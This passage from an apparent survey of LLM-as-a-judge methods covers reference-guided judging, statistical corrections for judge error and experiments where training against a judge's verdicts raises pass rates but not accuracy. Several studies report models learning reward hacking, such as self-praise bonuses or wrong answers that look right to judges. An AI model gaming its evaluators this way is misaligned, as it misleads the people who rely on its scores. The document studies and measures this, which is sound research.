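In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report far larger benefits from references in open-ended writing. They built a writing benchmark by deriving instructions from professional texts, which then served as the references. For 200 instructions, annotators rated nine model-written responses from 1 to 5, and a GPT-5.2 judge scored pairs of these responses. Feng and colleagues then removed one part of the judge's prompt at a time. The figures show the percentage of pairs for which the judge and the annotators preferred the same response.

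| Judge's prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Without the scoring scale | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| Without the list of qualities | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| Without the reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Removing the reference hurt results the most in every column, and the effect was largest for writing from scratch, the most open-ended of the four tasks. HREF shows the opposite pattern, with neither GPT-4 model gaining from a reference on generation.

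The annotation guidelines suggest why. In the gap-filling task, annotators saw the reference, which counted as a 4 out of 5, and were to give a 5 only to responses that surpassed it. If the other tasks worked the same way, the human ratings measured how each response compared with the reference, and a judge without the reference couldn't make that comparison.

The ablation also put the judge at a disadvantage. Its scoring scale for some tasks defines 6 points as equal to the reference, so removing the reference left the middle of the scale undefined. An accuracy of 56% is little better than guessing, even though the responses came from models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2. A judge with an intact reference-free prompt would very likely have done better. With only 50 instructions per task, the four-point gap between removing the scale and removing the reference in gap-filling is not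 meaningful, although the 36-point drop for writing from scratch is too large to be chance.

How the labels were made also affects how to read the other results. HREF's annotators worked without the reference, and giving it to a judge added at most 3.2 points. FRANK's labels record whether a sentence is faithful to the article, and adding the reference lowered accuracy. In LongJudgeBench's final-answer task, the label is defined by whether the solution matches the reference, and providing the reference added 27 points. The graders in Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment also used the same references as the judges.

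Task type confounds this comparison. Researchers tend to give annotators a reference when a task has one right answer, and a reference should help a judge most on those tasks. RAVEL is the exception because its tasks are open-ended. None of these five studies separated the effect of task type from the effect of showing annotators the reference. That would require having two panels rate the same responses, one with the reference and one without, and measuring how much the reference helps a judge match each panel.

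For now, evaluators have to decide whether the people they care about are better represented by a panel that has read the reference or one that hasn't. An annotator grading a lease calculation needs the worked answer, because a wrong figure will hurt the user. Someone who asks for a wedding speech will never see the reference speech, so a panel that has read it is making a comparison the user won't make.

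## Tests in which models are trained or revised against the score

The agreement figures so far come from responses that nobody had tuned to the judge. Once developers use a judge's score to choose responses or train a model, they get more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

Suppose a judge correctly rejects 90% of wrong answers, and a model writes 16 answers to a question that it always gets wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one answer is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, so a developer who keeps an accepted answer will usually end up with a wrong one. Training against the judge also makes the model write more answers like the accepted ones. Deutsch and colleagues argue that every reference-free score defines a text generator. This implies that training will cause such a shift, but not how large it will be.

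### Self-training on a judge's verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the drift on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the model in training and the judge. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model accepts or rejects each answer without a reference.
3. For each question, the procedure pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
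4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou also checked the reference-free judge against a gold reference by having a program compare each final answer with the number in the dataset's own solution. Neither the judge nor the training procedure received the results, so the model couldn't learn to satisfy this check.

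After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead used exact match with the reference as the training signal, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from the true accuracy, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

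The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers before training, and in one typical run it accepted 91% afterwards. More than two-thirds of the final gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before the first round.

### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f, \qquad \text{gap} = \text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

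Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it holds for any judge because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The experiments show how close the gap came to the bound.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
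| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Accuracy in the first two rows is low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning to leave plenty of wrong answers for training to exploit. With reasoning on, the model got few school arithmetic problems wrong, so the gap was small, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. A strong model would have the same problem on questions at the edge of its ability.

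### A panel of three judges

Adding judges from other developers helped surprisingly little. Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B judge the same answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if both of them and Qwen accepted it. After training, this panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs. In the run with the lowest figure, it accepted 55%, up from 44% before training. Llama alone accepted 57% in that run, so the other two judges rejected almost none of the wrong answers that Llama accepted.

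Training directly on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model that was not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%. The trained model had evidently learned to write errors that look right to judges in general.

The drift doesn't always happen, though. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

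### Answering before judging

Zhou then tried two ways of making the judge solve the problem. When told to work out the solution before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the self-trained model's wrong answers. In the second version, the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the model's answer only if the two matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the model's answer was in the prompt throughout.

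A judge that solves a problem before grading resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' model of grading, which accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works alone, so if it answers independently as a judge, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The first version of the judge accepted 71.9%, so it wasn't working independently.

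The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the second version. Zhou's ordinary judge had to reply in a short fixed format that puts the score before the explanation. If the judge told to "solve it first" used the same format, it may have given its score before doing any arithmetic, and part of the improvement would come simply from doing the arithmetic.

Zhou also trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers throughout training. The method prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

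Having a judge solve the problem before grading helps only if the judge can solve it. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with hidden tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap between the two from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches, and a search kept the two best from each batch as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a second, hidden set of tests.

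On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another fell into this category. Requiring the judge to solve the task first reduced the number to zero in both runs. On a task about parsing durations, the same requirement raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Opus's solution was wrong and the search converged towards it. Gozel tested only four small tasks, two of which showed no effect. He is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

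The pattern nevertheless matches earlier evidence. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, using a judge's own answer as a reference helped only on questions the judge had answered correctly, and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same result. Gozel also checked the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation toolkits. Of the 24 prompts for tasks where answering first would make sense, none had the judge answer first, and nine used the weaker instruction to work through the problem with the answer already in view.

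For open-ended requests, answering first isn't an option in this form, because a good response needn't match the judge's own.

### Accuracy on a fixed test is a weak guide to training

Open-ended tasks have no exact-match check, so researchers often treat a stronger judge's scores as the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring and some didn't. After training, both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test. But models trained with the non-reasoning judges got rising scores from those judges and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both. Even these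 high scores should be read with caution, because the study also showed that a model can score highly on a popular judge-scored benchmark without giving better answers.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied creative writing and found that reasoning judges were more accurate than non-reasoning judges on a fixed test, but often did worse when used in training. The two studies disagree about which kind of judge is better to train with, but agree that a fixed test isn't enough to decide.

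Models can also learn to exploit a judge that sees a reference. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models on the verdicts of such judges. The models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one run.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to the reward to observe a model learning to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric judge's score plus a bonus for one superficial feature, such as self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the total kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

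Some benchmarks can fail to detect this damage, as happened with one of these models. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, it scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5, though that difference may be noise. When the training data came from health conversations, the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score too.

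### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more accurate on fixed pairs when given explicit directions for using a reference. They then used those judges in training. They first trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate responses from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then wrote five new responses to each of 60,000 instructions and judged all ten possible pairs itself. Finally, they used DPO to train each model on the best and worst of its five responses to each instruction.

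In one version, the model judged with DeepSeek-V3's response as a reference, and in another it judged without one. Other versions replaced the judge with ROUGE, BERTScore, or the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval (AE) and scores on Arena-Hard (AH).

| Training | Llama, AE | Llama, AH | Qwen, AE | Qwen, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V3 only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
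| Then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The reference-guided judge beat the reference-free one in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest difference is within the margin of error. The reference-free judge beat both older reference-based metrics in every column. How a scorer uses a reference evidently matters as much as whether it has one.

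However, both benchmarks use GPT-4-class judges that compare each response with GPT-4's. GPT-4's response is a baseline and not a gold reference, so the apparent benefit of references was measured by reference-free judges. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so moving a small model's responses closer to DeepSeek-V3's should raise its scores whether the judges reward accuracy or style. Using ROUGE, which also rewards similarity to DeepSeek-V3's responses, produced a much smaller gain on AlpacaEval, so copied wording can't fully explain the improvement. But the scores don't distinguish better content from a subtler resemblance to those responses.

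Repeating the experiment with weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini, shrank the reference-guided judge's advantage for Llama to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but increased it to 16.6 on Arena-Hard. A gap this large suggests that either the two benchmarks measure different things or results vary considerably between training runs. With the original references, the clearest gains were in coding and mathematics, where references also help judges most when scoring fixed responses.

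### BLEU as a reward

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward instead of a judge. They first checked it against human votes on 889 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. With five references from strong models, BLEU picked the response people preferred 74.2% of the time. The reward model they later used for comparison agreed with the human votes 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer response agreed 65.1% of the time.

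They then trained three models on 5,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, on which the untrained models' BLEU scores were lowest. About half of the references in the pool came from people and the rest from language models. These are the average scores on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
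| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model for the larger Qwen, and slightly better for Llama, though training Llama to imitate the references worked better than either. The results with random rewards show that the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone.

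An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored these benchmarks too, but Chang and colleagues also had people compare 120 pairs of responses. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, both annotators were co-authors, and their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.34). On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model did better on two sets of questions and about equally well on a third.

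These results are surprising because the metric gives 0.81 to the false claim that salt raises the freezing point of water. A likely reason is that a model can't target that score directly. It would have to predict all but one word of the reference, and a model that can do that will usually get the remaining word right too. Training also lasted only one pass through the 5,000 instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what longer optimisation would do.

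ROUGE did much worse in Shi and colleagues' experiment than in Chang and colleagues', perhaps because Shi's models, unlike Chang's two Qwen models, had already learned to imitate the references and had little left to gain from overlapping with them more.

### Revising a response on a judge's feedback

A judge can also guide a model without training it, by listing faults for the model to fix. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to IFEval. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the faults, the original model revised its response, and IFEval's program checked whether the revision met the requirements. They ran similar tests on HaluEval's factual questions and GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one revision.

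| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the task or source material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with it | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| No faults listed, only "revise" | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Verdict of the checking program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

The judge behind the drop from 84% to 70% on IFEval saw only the response. An ordinary reference-free judge also sees the instruction, so its result is in the row below, where the figure rose to 88%. Feedback from the response-only judge led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. Over repeated rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

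In a more realistic test on the same 300 responses, the judge was given the user's request but not the specific requirements, as can happen when a company puts its formatting rules in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive. The share of requirements met fell by 8.0 points (95% interval 4.1 to 11.9), whereas telling the model only to revise had raised it by 5.9 points. The HaluEval judge in the second row is also realistic, because it had the question and lacked only the supporting passage. Revising with its feedback lowered accuracy by about four points, as did revising without feedback.

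Even with the full instruction, the judge's feedback was hardly better than none on IFEval, where the model could reread the instruction and find its own mistakes. On GSM8K, a bare request to revise was the most harmful, because it led the model to change 69 of 265 correct solutions to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model has nothing new to consult once it has solved a math problem, so it takes the request as a hint that its answer is wrong.

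The last row's advantage on GSM8K comes partly from the design. The program compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only when the answer was wrong, so it could never make a correct answer wrong. But its feedback didn't show where the mistake was. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge and was given the problem without the answer key, its feedback raised accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the program.

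## Validating a judge with few or no human labels

Labelling the 1,752 pairs in HREF took about 350 hours. A developer who needs a judge for a new product often has neither the time for this nor any reference answers. Some tests of a judge need no human labels, but they find only certain kinds of failure. Others use a small set of human labels to estimate how far off the judge's scores are.

### Checks that need no labels

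A developer can run the judge several times on the same prompts, run it again with the two responses swapped, or compare it with another judge. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching turned off, since a cache would return the same stored answer each time.

If two verdicts on the same pair conflict, at most one is right. So if each pair has one right verdict, and swapping the order changes the winner on a share $f$ of pairs, the judge's error rate over the two orders is at least $f/2$. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, so its error rate was at least 19%. Likewise, if two judges disagree on 30% of responses, at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more.

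These checks can therefore show that a judge is bad, but they set no upper limit on its errors. A judge that always preferred the response with more bullet points would give the same verdict every time, whatever the order of the responses, and would agree with every other judge that had the same bias. Tiwari's two small judges were highly repeatable but still agreed poorly with people.

We can test a judge more directly by editing a response in a way that has a known effect on its quality. In the road-salt example, changing "so the ice melts" to "which makes the ice melt" should not affect the score, while changing "lowers" to "raises" should reduce it. A judge that misses the second change will probably miss other reversed explanations. A judge that catches it may still miss kinds of errors we didn't think to test.

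Zhu built whole answers this way from claims that a checklist required and distractors that made a different point about the same topic, so the correct verdicts were known without annotators. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. But judges from the same family made almost no errors on an earlier, easier version of the test, so the error rate depends heavily on how subtle the distractors are.

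Reliability statistics that don't use human labels can't replace those labels. Readers can mistake one of these statistics, the dependability index, for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. Zhu calculated it on verdicts that contained no errors and got 0.54 to 0.68, although the accuracy of those verdicts was 1.

### Screening judges for a dental coach

In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues applied checks like these to an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and the researchers used them to train two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each on three amounts of data, producing six coaches. Each coach answered 200 held-out scenarios, and five LLM judges scored the 1,200 responses on seven qualities. For correctness and completeness, the judges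 also read Claude's feedback, which is a pseudo-reference because no expert had checked it. They scored the other five without a reference.

The procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what to measure and which of those things a judge can score.
2. Look for missing, out-of-range or constant scores.
3. Compare three judges that run on local computers with two larger commercial ones.
4. Test whether any judge favours models related to it.
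5. Check whether the choice between the coaches depends on the judge.
6. Have experts grade a sample, which the researchers have planned but not yet done.

The second stage included an unplanned edit test. Thirty-five of the Qwen coach's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of these had drifted into repeated, unrelated or invented text. All five judges scored them lower than the other responses on following instructions. Four also scored them 0.37 to 0.55 lower on relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the other responses.

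In the third stage, a local judge passed for a quality if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not clearly lower than their correlation with each other, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed for six of the seven qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B for one. Gemma's correlation for relevance was 0.16 lower than the commercial judges', but it passed because the interval ran from −0.36 to +0.01. With fewer responses, the intervals would have been wider, which would have made passing easier.

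The commercial judges were also a weak standard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave different correctness scores to 56% of responses, so at least one of them scored 28% or more of the responses wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39% of the responses from the Qwen coach with the most training data, while the other four judges flagged between 4.5% and 20%. Across both fully trained coaches, it flagged 39 responses that no other judge flagged. It may have caught errors that the others missed or flagged errors that weren't there, and DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without an expert. If it was right, a screen based on similarity between judges would penalise the best judge.

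No judge met the criterion for favouring its own family, and the two coaches did not differ on any quality under the study's rule. The researchers chose the Granite coach for expert review because it led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and quality and never hit the length limit. The screening identified the broken responses and reduced what experts had to read, but it remains unknown whether any judge is accurate.

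### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

With some human labels, a developer can estimate the judge's two error rates and adjust for them. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of a model's real wins that the judge recognises, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of its real losses that the judge recognises. If the true win rate is $w$, the judge will report

$$w' = q_1 w + (1-q_0)(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{w' + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

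Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate disease prevalence from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In the earlier example of 100 comparisons between models X and Y, $q_1$ was 0.90 and $q_0$ was 0.35. A judged win rate of 85% for X becomes 0.20/0.25 = 80%, which matches the human figure, but a judged rate of 70% becomes 0.05/0.25 = 20%. Because the denominator is 0.25, the formula multiplies every change in the judged rate by four, including changes due to chance. This denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

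Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In simulations, it contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. The corrected intervals are wider, however. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points.

A developer could also ignore the judge and average the human labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than this average only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

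### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating it into two rates:

1. The judge assesses a large set of responses.
2. People label a random sample of responses from the same source, and the judge assesses those too.
3. The evaluator calculates how far the judge's average on the sample is above or below the human average.
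4. The evaluator subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the large set.

The result is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random. A tuned version adds a weight $\lambda$, which controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat{w} = w_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(w'_{\text{all}} - w'_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the basic method, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with human ones.

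Suppose that the judge in the example also reads 10,000 further comparisons and prefers X in 82% of them. The 100 human labels then lead to quite different estimates:

| Method | Win rate of X | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 82% | ±0.8 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 68% | ±32 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | ±9.0 |
| Tuned version ($\lambda = 0.31$) | 79% | ±7.5 |
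| The 100 human labels alone | 80% | ±7.8 |

The uncorrected margin is tiny because it doesn't account for the judge's bias. With a judge this weak, the basic method does worse than using the human labels alone. The tuned method does slightly better, with the judge's 10,000 verdicts helping about as much as eight extra human labels would.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction in large samples. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, its tuned version is as precise as any method that makes no further assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a statistical model, which can let them differ between kinds of output.

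### When error rates don't carry over to a new model

A practical advantage of the older correction is that a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model gives a different share of good responses. However, the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model's responses as on the labelled ones.

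Small differences in a judge's error rates between models can reverse a ranking if the correction assumes the rates are equal. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 on model X, which is right 72% of the time. Model Y is right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity on Y is 0.50, while its sensitivity is still 0.90. The judge passes 76% of X's responses and 78% of Y's. Correcting both pass rates with X's error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 72% for X and 76% for Y.

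*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger reversal on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with an answer key. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
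| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected. Only prediction-powered inference clearly identified the better model, but it exaggerated that model's lead.

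Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model before sharing error rates. This requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving in labels, and a passed check doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference between two nearly equal models. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if it borrows another model's labels, it stays unbiased only with $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it identical to the older correction.

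The assumption is least likely to hold after a model has been trained against the judge. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, the judge accepted a much larger share of wrong answers after training, so error rates measured before training would no longer have applied.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then $n$ human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most

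$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels on their own. If the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

"No better" here means that the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The theorem also assumes that both sets of verdicts are yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. The example above meets these conditions, since the judge agrees with the person 79% of the time and X's win rate is 80%. Its $\rho$ is 0.28, so the gain is about 8%, far below the limit.

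The condition is more likely to hold when a strong model takes an exam than when two equal models are compared. Suppose X should win half its comparisons and the judge is right 90% of the time, whichever model is better. The judge's agreement rate then exceeds X's win rate, so the limit of two doesn't apply. Here $\rho = 0.8$, and each human label is worth 2.8 labels used without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains in practice. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, it reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of less than two for every model. On MMLU, an older set of exam questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated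 model could in principle cut the labels needed to a quarter.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of responses could still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without more information, we can be sure it ranks two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### Choosing which responses people label

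These methods label a random sample, and a small random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to avoid unlucky samples when the aim is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones:

1. The judge and several other models score every response.
2. The method calculates the judge's average correlation with the other models over the whole set.
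3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label and calculates the same average for each.
4. People label the subset whose average is closest to that of the whole set, and their labels give the estimate.

Metric Match is based on the premise that if a subset misrepresents how the judge correlates with other models, it will also misrepresent how the judge correlates with people. Across 15 datasets and four correlation measures, Metric Match reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, thereby saving 32.5% of the labels. It also beat random selection 65% of the time at deciding whether a judge was above a required level of reliability.

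The savings are useful but modest, and the method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. The standard intervals for random samples don't strictly apply either. If the human panel responds to something that no model measures, as SummEval's crowdworkers seemed to, matching on the models' scores should do little better than chance.

### Calibrating on items that have references

Many test sets mix questions that have a reference answer with requests that don't. On the questions with reference answers, a developer can run the judge without showing it the references, then score the same responses against the references and count the judge's errors. This requires no human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend such a trial before using a judge without references. Zhu advises teams with trusted labels for only part of a test set to report error rates for that part, broken down by checklist item.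 In Zhu's study, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team can use the breakdown to decide which items to rewrite.

The error rates may not apply to the rest of the test set, because questions with references tend to have short, checkable answers. Even among such questions, the error rates can vary widely. When Gemma 4 31B judged Gemma 3's answers in Fiedler's study, $J$ was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. That gap could be measured because the questions had an answer key, but open-ended tasks such as writing a wedding speech have nothing comparable, so a gap between them and biology questions would go undetected.

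Picking questions at random and then paying experts to write references for them is safer. A reference-guided judge could label the responses to those questions, and prediction-powered inference could extend the result to the whole set. The judge's errors would become part of the standard, so people should check some of its verdicts. This works for factual and numerical questions, but people still have to provide the labels for something like a wedding speech.

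### What a validation report should state

The figures in such a report mean little without these details:

- Panel: who the raters were, how many judged each item, and how well they agreed with one another.
- Materials: whether the raters and the judge saw a reference, a source text or a rubric, and whether they saw the same things.
- Statistic: how it treats ties, a chance-corrected figure such as kappa beside raw agreement, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity given separately.
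- Level: whether the agreement concerns individual responses or the ranking of whole models, and which models those were.
- Interval: whether it covers the choice of instructions, the size of the labelled sample and variation between runs of the judge. Comparisons between models should resample the same instructions for both.

Norman and colleagues would also have evaluators report the judge's position bias and results from at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Fiedler asks evaluators to say whether they reused error rates across models and, when $J$ is low, to make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

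For the judge in the running example, the report would state that one person compared models X and Y on 100 instructions without a reference. The judge agreed with that person on 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.28 (0 to 0.55). Its sensitivity was 90%. Its specificity was 35%, with a wide interval (14% to 56%) because the person preferred Y only 20 times. The best estimate of X's win rate is 79% (72% to 87%). These results are enough to conclude that this person prefers X, but not to use the judge on a third model.
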